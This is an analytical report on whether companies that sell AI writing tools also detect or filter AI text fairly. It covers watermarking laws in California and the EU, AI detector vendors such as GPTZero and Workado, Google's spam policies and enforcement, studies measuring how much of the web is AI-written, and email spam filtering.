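California has its own AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as the EU's duty for new systems. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each must offer the public a free tool to check whether its system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. A provider that breaks the rules can owe $5,000 per violation for each day it continues. The first version of the bill also covered text, but the final Act doesn't require a detection tool for it.

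The reason is probably technical. The Act requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in their media, giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, as far as feasible. The free tool reads this information. An image or audio file can carry it in metadata, or in a watermark with room for an identifier. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, no file goes with it. Text watermarks like those Anthropic and OpenAI use also can't carry that much information in a short passage, and their detectors only estimate whether the words match a key.

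Legislators were also particularly worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. A fake recording of a politician can do harm because people believe the event took place, whereas AI authorship doesn't make a false claim in an email more believable. This may have made detecting AI text seem less urgent, though teachers and editors still need a way to do it.

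As a result, OpenAI's existing public tools for images and audio covered much of what California required, and the company had no reason under the Act to make a text detector public. CREATe suggests that Anthropic's new marks might also be partly for the California law. That could be true of the marks on Claude's media files, but not of its text watermark.

### Did the law make the difference?

The best evidence that the EU's law changed OpenAI's behaviour is that ChatGPT watermarks eligible users' text in Paris, where the law requires it, but not in New York, even though the product and technology are the same. OpenAI describes the limited rollout as a way to learn from real use. That may be true, but it could have learned from volunteers in any country since 2023. Anthropic also names the EU law as its reason for watermarking.

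The law also reduces the problem OpenAI found in its survey. A company that obeys the law doesn't lose European users to a large rival without a watermark, because the rival has to add one too. Users can still avoid the watermark by running an open model themselves, but that takes more effort than opening a different chatbot. Outside the EU, companies still have a reason not to add watermarks before their rivals do.

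Google is an exception. It tested its SynthID text watermark on live Gemini traffic and published the results in 2024, well before Article 50 applied. InfoQ (2026) reports that SynthID is part of Gemini's production system and that Google has released an open-source version of the text watermark. So a company that sells AI writing can watermark it without being legally required to. Google may have been less afraid of losing users because it earns most of its money elsewhere, or because few users noticed the watermark. It may also have expected the EU's rules, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024.

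We can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI waited mainly because of money or concerns about fairness, since either would lead it to watermark only where it had to. Its technology also changed. textGrain preserves more variety in ChatGPT's answers than some older schemes do, so OpenAI might eventually have released it without a law.

A duty to watermark also doesn't guarantee that detection will be useful. Masnick argues that the law responded to a threat that never really materialised, and that it will mostly burden people who use AI properly, while anyone with bad intentions can rewrite the text. He is probably right about determined fraudsters. But with access to the detectors, platforms could still catch much of the text that people paste unchanged. Neither the Code nor the companies' current rules guarantee that access.

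### Grammarly, Superhuman and GPTZero

Some companies sell detection alongside their writing tools. Grammarly already had its own AI detector when its parent company, Superhuman (called Grammarly until 2025), agreed to buy GPTZero, another detector. The Next Web's *A Princeton grad's $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* reports that the companies didn't disclose the price and that the data firm PitchBook valued GPTZero at more than $88 million.

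Superhuman argues that writers and readers have the same need, because readers want to know where a text came from and writers want to show that their work is their own. It plans to offer GPTZero inside its assistant, which works across a million apps and websites, so that people can check a text where they read or write it. It also expects GPTZero's knowledge of AI writing to complement what Superhuman has learned from 40 million daily users about how people write.

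Its most convincing argument concerns records of the writing process. Grammarly's Authorship feature and GPTZero's Replay can show how a document was written, including which parts the writer typed and which they pasted in. If Grammarly's own AI supplied a sentence, Grammarly can record that directly rather than guess from the style. Such a record gives an honest student much better evidence than a detector's score. The record isn't conclusive, because someone can read an AI answer on one screen and type it out on another.

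Superhuman also notes that detectors trained on different data flag different sentences, so people like to consult more than one. This is a less convincing reason for one company to own two. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. If the company trains both on the same data, their mistakes will coincide more often, and a teacher will learn less by using the second to confirm the first.

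The conflict of interest is most likely to matter for text that a person drafted and AI polished. Grammarly's customers produce a lot of it, and people don't agree on when polishing becomes AI writing. If GPTZero flagged such text often, some students would stop paying for Grammarly's suggestions. Superhuman could avoid this by raising GPTZero's threshold, or by training it to treat light rewriting as human. Many teachers would consider that sensible, so a lenient result wouldn't prove the company was protecting its sales.

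Outsiders could test for favouritism by taking a set of human drafts, polishing half with Grammarly and half with a rival's tool to a similar degree, and running them all through GPTZero. If GPTZero flagged Grammarly's versions less often than the rival's after the purchase but not before it, ownership would be a plausible explanation. The public record of GPTZero's scores before the purchase could provide a baseline, but testers would need to keep the texts and the dates.

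### Selling a humanizer with a detector

A vendor that sells a humanizer may prefer its detector to be too strict. Grammarly, QuillBot and Undetectable AI all offer both kinds of tool, so a person can check a text, see a worrying score and then use the same company's product to change it.

Suppose 1,000 students check essays they wrote themselves, and one in five of those flagged buys a $10 rewrite. The vendor earns $20 if the detector's false positive rate is 1%, and $300 if it is 15%. Wrongful flags therefore earn the vendor money, whereas wrongful blocks cost the company money in the cut-off formula. The vendor's main restraint is its reputation, but a frightened student has no easy way to find out that the score was wrong.

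The incentive reverses once the customer has paid, because the vendor then wants its detector to pass the rewritten text, whether or not other detectors would. A drop from 90% to 5% on the vendor's own scale is therefore weak evidence of what a school's software will report. I know of no evidence that any of these companies sets its thresholds this way. Outsiders could easily check by running the detectors on the same set of human-written texts, because a detector with inflated scores would flag far more of them than its competitors would.

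The EU's Code forbids signatories from selling or promoting tools whose purpose is to get around the markings in AI content. This might not cover a humanizer advertised as a way to improve tone, even though a thorough rewrite also destroys a watermark. The rule also doesn't bind vendors that haven't signed the Code. However, a humanizer that uses a language model generates text itself, so Article 50 seems to require its provider to mark the rewritten version. The vendor could reply that it only offers standard editing, but that is hard to reconcile with a promise to make AI text look human.

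Writefull, which sells AI editing tools for academic writing, withdrew its AI detector. A company that stops offering a detector no longer profits from false alarms or decides how strictly to judge its customers. But the withdrawal doesn't make AI-edited papers easier to identify, and journals must rely on detectors from companies that know less about how Writefull's tools change a text.

### Companies that profit from alarm

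Standalone detection companies have no writing tool to protect, but they sell more when people worry about AI text. Superhuman's announcement of the GPTZero purchase uses this worry as a sales argument. It puts the share of new online articles that are mainly AI-generated at 50% and repeats a prediction that the internet will be entirely AI-made in five years. For that to happen, recent growth would have to continue until people stopped publishing their own writing online.

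Estimates of how much text is AI-written usually depend on a detector, and its mistakes can inflate the total. Suppose 10% of articles are AI-written, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 14% of all articles, so a vendor that published the raw count would overstate the number of AI-written articles by 40%. This is easy to correct if the error rates are known, but the vendor has a reason not to, because a higher figure attracts more attention.

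These companies don't always gain from being strict. A school that wrongly accuses students faces appeals and angry parents, and may cancel its contract. Detection companies therefore compete on low false positive rates as well as on how much AI text they catch. But few customers can measure either rate, because they rarely know for certain who wrote the texts they check, so it is tempting for companies to advertise accuracy figures that customers are unlikely to test.

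In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado for advertising its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. A coin toss would be right about half the time. According to the FTC, Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

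Under a settlement the FTC finalised in August 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. Workado previously traded as Content at Scale, which sold AI-written blog posts, so it had profited both from producing AI text and from the demand for detecting it.

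The case gives customers some protection against invented accuracy figures, whether or not the seller also offers writing tools. But the case rests on the law against deceptive advertising, which applies to what a company tells its customers. If a company publishes no accuracy figure, or keeps a good detector to itself, the FTC has no claim to test.

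## Has Google gone easier on mass-produced pages since it began selling AI writing?

Google earns money from many of the pages its search engine ranks, because its AdSense service places ads on other people's websites and splits the revenue with the owners. Since August 2023, Google has also charged businesses for an AI assistant that drafts text in Gmail and Google Docs. Demoting mass-produced pages can therefore cost Google ad revenue and may annoy people who pay for its AI. The advertising conflict is much older than generative AI and became acute in 2011.

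### Content farms and Panda

Demand Media, which started in 2006, used software to find what people were searching for and assigned freelancers to write articles on those topics. An analyst told Fortune (2011) that the company had produced two million articles in a year. Its revenue in 2010 was $253 million. Some of the articles were useful, but others covered topics like how to put on a Speedo, and critics called the company a content farm.

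Demand depended on Google for money and readers. Google supplied 26% of Demand's revenue in the first half of 2010, or about $30 million, according to Domain Name Wire, which read Demand's filing for a stock market listing. Search engines, mainly Google, also sent Demand's websites more than 40% of their traffic. Google needed Demand much less. Even if Google kept as much ad money as it passed on to Demand, it would have made only about $60 million a year from the arrangement, or 0.2% of its 2010 revenue of $29 billion. Fortune (2010) warned investors that Google could bury Demand's pages whenever it wanted.

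Two months later, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change, later known as Panda, that lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or added little of value. It noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on which sites people had blocked from their own results. That affected roughly another 2% of US queries.

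Demand Media's best-known site, eHow, gained visitors at first because Panda had demoted other sites, including Demand's AnswerBag and Livestrong. The April changes demoted eHow too. SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?* cites an estimate by the research firm Hitwise that Demand's traffic from Google had fallen 40% by then. By early May the company's shares had lost nearly 30% of their value.

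With Panda, Google was willing to demote sites that earned it money, at least when the amount was small. Its net loss was probably even smaller, because the pages that replaced them may also have carried Google's ads. Panda is weaker evidence of what Google would do if a large part of its revenue were at stake.

### The rules on machine-written text

For years, Google's guidelines for website owners simply listed "automatically generated content" as a violation. Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content* quotes a more detailed page, which said Google might act if the owner meant the content to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The page's examples included unchecked machine translations and text that was stuffed with search keywords and made no sense to a reader.

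John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, expected the rule to change as machines wrote better. In 2019 he could imagine Google allowing machine-written text in a few years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Someday Machine Written Content Will Be Okay With Google Webmaster Guidelines* (2019). In April 2022 he still said that text from OpenAI's GPT-3 might be a little better than what older tools produced, but that it was automatically generated and "we would consider that to be spam" (full answer in The Next Web, 2022).

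Around the same time, Google added the condition about manipulating rankings to its main guideline. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines* (2022) treated this as no change, since the detailed page had long included the condition. In November, weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's Danny Sullivan said that the problem was content written mainly for search engines, whether by people or by software.

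On 8 February 2023, Google (2023) said it would reward quality however people produced it, and that AI would give a page no special advantage. It compared AI text with the mass-produced human writing of about ten years earlier, when it had responded by improving its ranking systems and nobody had expected it to ban human authors.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, two days before it published the guidelines. The Decoder's *Google won't penalize AI content, introduces new AI content guidelines* called the policy inevitable, arguing that Google could hardly exclude other people's AI text from search results while putting its own AI answers at the top. Google replied that it was only restating what it had said several times.

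The written rule supports Google's reply, because its wording about intent is older than ChatGPT. But Mueller's reading of the rule in 2022 was clearly stricter than the 2023 guidance. Google may have changed its mind because it was about to launch a chatbot, or because models had improved, as Mueller's 2019 condition required. Both happened at once, so the timing doesn't show which was the reason.

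Google's next change, made after it had started charging for AI writing, broadened the rule. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) replaced the ban on automatically generated content with one on "scaled content abuse", which applies whether or not the pages were automated. Google explained that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality pages came purely from automation.

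### How Google decides a case

Google's current spam policies define scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. A plumber could probably have AI write ten pages that answer customers' common questions and give the firm's own prices without breaking this rule. But if a marketer has AI write a page for every combination of 50 repairs and 400 towns, and the 20,000 pages differ only in the repair and town names, that is almost certainly abuse. It would be equally abusive if freelancers had written the pages.

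Google has to infer an owner's purpose from the pages. Its examples of abuse include using AI to generate many pages that add no value, copying and rewording other sites, stitching together pieces of existing pages, and spreading the content over several websites to hide how much there is. The policy doesn't define "many" or "value", which makes it harder for spammers to stay just within the rule and for outsiders to prove that Google has failed to apply it.

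Google's automated systems find most violations, but a person sometimes reviews a site and imposes a penalty called a manual action. Either way, the site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google notifies the owner of a manual action, and the owner can ask Google to reconsider.

Google also pays people to rate samples of its results using published guidelines. Under the 2025 edition, a page gets the worst rating if almost all of its main content is copied or paraphrased with no effort or added value. It gets a slightly better rating if someone made a minimal effort to edit or select the material. PPC Land notes that raters can judge this without determining how the page was made.

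Google's spam policies also apply to results from its own properties. This doesn't fully answer The Decoder's point, because Google shows its own AI summaries above the results and doesn't have to rank them against other pages. In May 2026 Google extended the policies to these summaries, but only to stop other people from manipulating them.

### Enforcement since 2024

Practical Ecommerce reported that Google issued manual actions to many sites with a lot of AI-generated and low-grade content when it introduced the new rule in March 2024. Google also improves its automated systems through what it calls spam updates. Its public log of ranking changes lists one such update in 2023, three in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026 up to 11 November.

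If selling AI writing had made Google steadily more lenient, we might expect fewer updates over time. Google released few in 2025, but 2026 doesn't fit that pattern. The number of updates is a poor measure of strictness, though, because one large update can remove more pages than four small ones. Google gave the share of queries that Panda affected in 2011, but declined to give one for the August 2025 update when Search Engine Roundtable asked.

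Google attributes the busy year to people publishing far more. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, passes on an attendee's notes from a Google event in Barcelona, where staff said they now use AI to catch more spam. Gary Illyes of Google warned that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam, the practice of buying or planting links to raise a site's ranking. He also said Google filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, but Schwartz notes that the figure is old.

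The August 2026 update gives the most detailed picture of what Google acts on. Google published no list of targets, according to PPC Land (2026), so the evidence comes from site owners and consultants. GSQI's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* describes four anonymous sites that fell sharply:

- one covered a sensitive subject in many countries with pages assembled from templates and AI text, and lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries
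- one copied product listings from Amazon, added AI text underneath and earned commission on the links, and lost its rankings for more than 14,000 queries
- one had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them made from templates, alongside some apparently genuine contributions from users
- one had grown to more than 250,000 pages and sent visitors to a riskier site when they clicked

All four had problems that a reader would notice regardless of who wrote the text, which fits a rule about purpose and value. But consultants hear mainly from owners whose sites have fallen, so to judge how strict Google was, we would also need to know how many similar sites kept their rankings. The cases also show a delay, because a site can lose 200,000 rankings only after Google's everyday systems have given it those rankings.

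Some observers suspected that Google had moved staff from fighting spam to working on Gemini. An AI business could weaken a filter by drawing resources away from it, even if nobody wanted to protect AI customers. Meta similarly told its safety staff to limit their computing use, partly to free capacity for AI. Rajan Patel, a vice-president of engineering for Google Search, said that the spam team was still well resourced (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Confirms Search Spam Team Is Fighting & Well Resourced*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but four updates in a year suggest that the team is at least active.

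Regulation has weakened one kind of enforcement in Europe. Google has a separate policy against publishing outsiders' pages on a trusted website just to benefit from its ranking. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this policy have not affected results for users in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead rank the part of the site that hosts those pages separately. It made the change after talks with the European Commission, and it still worries that a broad reading of EU competition rules could stop it from dealing with real threats. The exception doesn't cover scaled content abuse.

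### How much of the web is AI-written?

To tell whether Google filters out AI pages, we first need to know how many there are. In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran every page through Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, and also ran the English pages through a second detector, Binoculars. They then corrected the results for both detectors' mistakes.

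By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found only 10% in July 2026, using the same free detector on 10,000 English-language pages from the same archive. The gap between the two figures is much too large for a month's growth to explain.

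Part of the difference is that the Pew figure is a raw count of flagged pages. If *f* is the share of pages a detector flags, *a* its false positive rate and *m* its miss rate, then the true share of AI pages is

(*f* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*)

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so *a* is about 1%. With *f* at 10%, the true share would be 24% only if the detector missed about 62% of AI pages. The rest of the gap probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as menus and login pages, which AI is unlikely to have written. Language doesn't help explain the gap, because the team found more AI text in English than in other languages.

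Both figures include pages older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages with a publication date after its release. But only 10–15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these aren't a random sample of the web.

AI text is also less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score Google's founders invented to rank search results, based on how many other important sites link to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the highest-scoring sites and 27.5% of pages on the lowest-scoring ones. The gap barely changed when they compared pages of similar length and language on similar kinds of site. So a search engine that favours well-linked sites will show a smaller share of AI text than the web contains, even if it doesn't try to filter it out.

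### AI pages in search results

Low-quality search results are older than ChatGPT. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 product review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines, have more links that earned the owner a commission, and show signs of lower text quality. Google's updates reduced this kind of spam, but mostly for a short time, though its results did contain somewhat less commission-driven spam over the year. They measured spam and text quality rather than AI authorship, so the study is a useful baseline but doesn't show how Google treats AI text.

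In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites written almost entirely by AI. They ran the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and fed the spread of scores into a simple classifier. In their tests, the classifier missed about 1.5% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites. With only one page per site, it missed up to about 15% of AI sites.

They then sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and classified 18,169 of the sites that appeared in the top 20 results. AI had written most of the text on 13.6% of them. For 44% of the questions, at least one such site was in the top ten. Within the top 20, these sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

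Microsoft owns Bing and also sells AI writing tools, so it faces a similar conflict. But the near-equal rankings don't show that Bing is lenient. A search engine that judged pages only on usefulness would rank good AI pages as high as good human ones, and He and Govindan didn't measure how useful the pages were. They also couldn't see any AI sites that Bing had already pushed out of the top 20.

The search marketing firm Graphite reported in 2025 that AI had written about 14% of the articles in Google's search results, and classed roughly half of newly published articles at the time as AI-written. The gap between those figures exaggerates how strongly Google filters AI text, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT and favour well-linked sites, where AI text is less common anyway.

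He and Govindan also found AdSense ads on 16.9% of AI-dominated sites and 12.1% of other sites. Advertising services that accept only higher-quality sites were less common on the AI-dominated ones. Google therefore has some revenue to lose if it demotes AI-dominated sites, although most of them showed no AdSense ads.

In the largest group that He and Govindan linked to one owner, 18 AI-dominated sites shared a single AdSense account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. Google lists spreading content over several sites to hide its scale as an example of abuse, and it could find such networks the way He and Govindan did, by using the AdSense account number visible in the sites' code. He and Govindan don't report how Google ranked the 18 sites, so its search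 team may already have demoted them while its ad business continued to pay the owner.

### Does SynthID affect ranking?

Google can test text for SynthID, the watermark that Gemini adds, so it could treat Gemini's text differently from other text in its search results. Its main public statements, the 2023 guidance and the rule on scaled content, don't mention SynthID. The guidance says that SpamBrain, Google's spam detection system, looks for patterns that identify spam "however it is produced".

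This is not a denial. Google could use the watermark as one sign that someone had pasted thousands of unedited pages from a chatbot, and still judge the pages by their value. Demoting pages for the watermark alone would contradict its stated policy.

Marketers who claim that Google demotes watermarked text would need more evidence than a few pages that fell in the rankings. The watermark survives best in unedited text, which is also more likely to be thin and repetitive, so the pages may have fallen for that reason instead. A fair test would be to publish equally useful articles on matching new websites, half with the watermark and half without, and compare their rankings over several months.

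### Why do bad pages still get through?

Google's own explanation is volume, which is partly convincing. If the number of spam pages doubles and the miss rate stays the same, twice as many get through. But mass production also gives a search engine more pages to judge a site by. In He and Govindan's study, error rates fell steeply when they looked at 15 pages instead of one, and Google can look at every page on a 20,000-page site.

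Better models make detection harder. When He and Govindan made test sites with nine newer models, their system missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and most of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caught most of the sites from the other three, which included DeepSeek V3.2. It also missed all 67 sites they made with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder. They identified all the Wix sites with the commercial version of Pangram, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Google has much more money than a university and could train its own detector, so it has less reason than researchers to be deterred by the cost.

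Google's policy requires it to recognise worthless text rather than AI text. AI has made that harder too, because a model can write fluent, well-organised paragraphs that contain nothing new, whereas a content farm's hurried article often looked hurried. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) reports on work by Google's researchers suggesting that filters that judge content quality may no longer be enough. This explanation fits the August cases, in which the sites were identifiable by their scale, templates and copied listings as well as by their prose.

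So much AI text remains in Google's results by design, because Google focuses on quality and has no rule against AI text itself. The number of AI pages in the results therefore doesn't show that the spam filter has failed. The policy also suits a company that sells AI writing, but it would be sensible even for a company that didn't.

Weak competition may matter more than any of these. In August 2024, the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. He cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would lose little or no search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. He treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would lose users if it did the same.

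In the cut-off formula, this means Google bears only a small share, *s*, of the harm from bad results. With the same numbers as before and no generation tool, lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the cut-off from 0.36 to 0.63. Adding tool revenue of 2 had raised it only to 0.50. A search monopoly could therefore be more lenient than an integrated company with strong competitors, even if it had never sold any AI text. The finding also weakens the hope, based on de Cornière and Taylor's model, that tool revenue will make a search engine stricter, because that happens only when users readily leave over poor results.

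The study predates ChatGPT, and people who are tired of bad results can now ask a chatbot instead. That gives Google a new reason to keep its results clean, which may be one cause of the more frequent updates in 2026. But Google also has its own chatbot, so it doesn't lose everyone who gives up on ordinary search.

The public evidence doesn't show that Google has gone easier on mass-produced pages since 2023. Its written rule became broader, and its spam updates have recently become more frequent. But the evidence doesn't rule out favouritism in doubtful cases, where the cut-off formula predicts it. Outsiders could test for the influence of ad revenue by taking a few thousand AI-dominated sites of similar size and quality and comparing how far those with and without AdSense fall after the next spam update. Testing for the influence of AI sales would require Google's help, because only Google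 can check which of those sites contain Gemini's watermark.

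## Do email providers that write messages still filter spam well?

Google and Microsoft run two of the world's largest email services. Both offer AI tools that draft messages, and both filter incoming mail. A company that does both has more reason to filter strictly in email than in search, because its own users receive the spam and the senders usually pay it nothing. Better writing also gives spammers only limited help, since spam filters use much more than the text of a message.

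### How a spam filter decides

A filter first checks whether a message comes from the domain in its sender's address. The SPF standard lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner tell other providers what to do with mail that fails these checks. A message that passes can still be spam, because a spammer can set up all three for a new domain.

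Spam filters also look at the sender's record. SenderBase, an early reputation service, drew on data from more than 50,000 internet providers, universities and companies, according to Internet News' *IronPort*. It used over 50 measures, such as how much mail a server sent, how long it had been sending and whether it accepted mail in return. Mail systems that used its scores could slow suspicious senders without blocking them completely.

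Complaints feed into that record. Google advises bulk senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that helps people clean up their inboxes. Complaints are unreliable, though, because people sometimes report mail they signed up for. Datamation described a 2004 study of 22,000 AOL users who had subscribed to newsletters, in which 2.1% reported a newsletter as spam within 60 days. Even among those who had confirmed their subscription a second time, 1.4% did. Some services rely more on spam traps, which are addresses that nobody has ever used for ordinary mail. Anyone who writes to one has probably harvested it from a web page.

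The filter also examines the message's wording and compares its links with lists of sites advertised in earlier spam. AI can improve the wording, but it can't give a new domain a history or remove a known scam site from a list.

In a simplified example, a filter starts with even odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by how much more common each piece of evidence is in spam than in wanted mail. Suppose a message comes from a new domain (20 times as common in spam), has a suspicious link (10 times) and uses pushy wording (10 times). If these pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that the message is spam are 2,000 to 1. If AI rewrites the text so the wording no longer suggests spam, the odds fall to 200 to 1, which is still a 99.5% chance of spam.

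Now suppose that a fraudster has hacked an account with a good record, which halves the odds that the message is spam, and that the link is only 4 times as common in spam. The odds are then 20 to 1, or 95%, with pushy wording and 2 to 1, or 67%, after the rewrite, so a filter with a 90% threshold would block the first version and deliver the second. Fluent text helps the fraudster most when the other evidence is weak. It may also delay complaints, because a convincing fraud takes longer to recognise.

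### What Google and Microsoft offer

In January 2026, Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that everyone could use Help Me Write, which drafts or polishes messages, for free. It had been a premium feature, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google kept Proofread, which checks grammar, tone and style, for paying subscribers. Google said Gmail had 3 billion users, but the new features started in the US and in English. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant that can draft and rewrite mail in Outlook.

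Email providers charge the same for AI writing tools whether or not the messages are delivered, so this revenue gives them a reason to filter leniently only if customers cancel when their messages are blocked. But someone who uses Help Me Write to reply to a landlord will rarely have a message blocked.

### What the filters claim to catch

Google has given nearly the same figure for Gmail's spam blocking for years. TechRadar reported in 2019 that Gmail blocked 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* put the figure at more than 99.9% in December 2024. Google's undated page *Email that keeps your private information safe* also gives more than 99.9%, and adds that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute.

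Gmail blocks about 14 billion spam messages a day. If those make up 99.9% of all spam sent to its users, Gmail misses about 14 million a day, or one per user every seven months. Many people find unwanted mail in their inbox far more often, presumably because Google's figures exclude marketing from shops they once bought from.

The 99.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 claim that a new language model trained on spam and phishing helped Gmail block 20% more spam, reported in 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam could block only 0.1% more, even if it became perfect. The 20% must therefore refer to a narrower group of messages, or partly reflect a rise in spam. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier.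 This figure is more useful because it concerns messages that got through, but it depends on people continuing to report them.

In July 2025, Microsoft began publishing comparisons with its competitors, acknowledging "limited transparency and standardization" in how companies measured email security. The comparisons use real mail, and the testing company SE Labs reviewed the method. They cover Defender, the security product Microsoft sells to organisations, so they don't measure how well Microsoft protects people with free Outlook accounts.

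Microsoft (2026) reports that, from February to April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best of the rival filters that organisations place in front of it. Products that check mail after Defender increased the catch of malicious mail by an average of 0.13%, of spam by 0.28% and of promotional mail by 16.85%. For malicious mail, that is another 130 messages for every 100,000 that Defender caught. Defender must have missed more than that, because the figure excludes messages that both filters missed.

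Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that Microsoft credits an add-on only when it moves a message that has already arrived. Check Point's product stops most threats before then, so they don't count toward the product's score. The paper cites a ranking by the research firm Gartner, which put Check Point first of 14 products for core email protection and Defender joint eighth. Check Point had an obvious reason to choose that ranking, but its objection to Microsoft's method is fair.

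The gap between malicious and promotional mail appears to fit the cut-off formula, which predicts a filter that is strict on blatant cases and lenient on doubtful ones. A simpler explanation is that people ask for some newsletters and disagree about which ones they want, so a filter that blocked them all would make many mistakes. Microsoft has since built a Promotions folder for Outlook, which it plans to switch on by default.

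### Who pays for a missed message?

When a spam filter misses a scam, one of the email provider's own users has to deal with it. Meta's users also had to deal with scam ads, but Meta earned money by showing them. An email provider earns nothing from delivering a stranger's message, so the main downside of blocking it is the risk of losing mail the user wanted.

Microsoft even earns money from strict filtering, because organisations pay for Defender and can buy a competitor's filter if it disappoints them. People with free accounts have less power over their provider, because changing an email address is a nuisance and they usually can't recover money lost to fraud from the provider. The provider therefore bears much of the harm from annoying spam but a smaller share of the losses from fraud.

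Spam that a provider's users send to other services harms the people who use those services. It can also hurt the provider, because other companies may start to distrust its servers and block its honest customers' mail too.

### IronPort and SpamCop

Some companies have earned money from senders while helping to filter their mail. IronPort sold equipment for sending bulk email to businesses, and filtering equipment to organisations that received it. In 2002 it started Bonded Sender, a list of approved senders whose mail could get past participating providers' spam filters, according to Chief Marketer's *Return Path Takes Over Anti-Spam Service*. High-volume senders had to post a bond of at least $50,000, Internet News' *NAI Links With IronPort’s Bonded Sender Program* (2003) reported. If enough recipients complained, the sender lost part of the bond for each complaint. Hotmail and MSN used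 the list, and the privacy organisation TRUSTe administered its standards, according to ClickZ's *Return Path Acquires Bonded Sender*.

In June 2003, IronPort bought SpamCop, which collected spam reports and published a list of suspect servers. Other companies used the list to block mail. The purchase became public only in November, after reporters started looking into it, according to Techdirt's *Whose Side Is IronPort On?* (2003). Some of IronPort's customers were on SpamCop's blocklist at the time. SpamCop's founder, Julian Haight, had doubts about Bonded Sender and told The New York Times, "I am not sure all its standards are tough enough" (quoted in securitas, 2003, *IronPort Arms Both Sides In Spam War*).

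The obvious risk was that SpamCop would be lenient with IronPort's customers. A year later, Haight told Datamation that he was "still pretty much the owner" of the blocklist. IronPort used SpamCop's complaint data mostly to check applicants to Bonded Sender, so owning SpamCop helped it choose better customers. Critics at the time mainly accused SpamCop of blocking too much legitimate mail. One bulk mailer sued both companies, and in June 2004 a federal judge refused its request for a preliminary injunction (Armstrong, 2004, *OptInRealBig.com v. IronPort Systems*).

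This is some evidence against favouritism, but Haight had an interest in defending his list. A better check would have been whether listing an IronPort customer took more complaints than listing a similar sender that used other equipment. IronPort sold Bonded Sender to the email company Return Path in 2005, though IronPort's chief executive joined Return Path's board.

### Goodmail

Goodmail's CertifiedEmail, which AOL and Yahoo announced in February 2006, created a more direct conflict. Approved companies paid Goodmail for each message, and Goodmail shared the money with the recipient's email provider. Certified messages skipped part of AOL's spam filtering and appeared with their images. The price was $2 to $3 per 1,000 messages, according to a USA Today article that Mclane (2006) reposted in *AOL, Yahoo to start charging for the ability to pass mail filters*.

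The digital rights group EFF (2006) argued that letting senders pay to bypass spam filters would give AOL and Yahoo a reason to treat more ordinary mail as spam, because bypassing a filter is worth more when the filter is bad. A vendor that sells a humanizer alongside an AI detector has the same incentive. EFF was especially worried about charities and small mailing lists that couldn't afford the fee. It later proposed that AOL certify senders without taking a share of the money.

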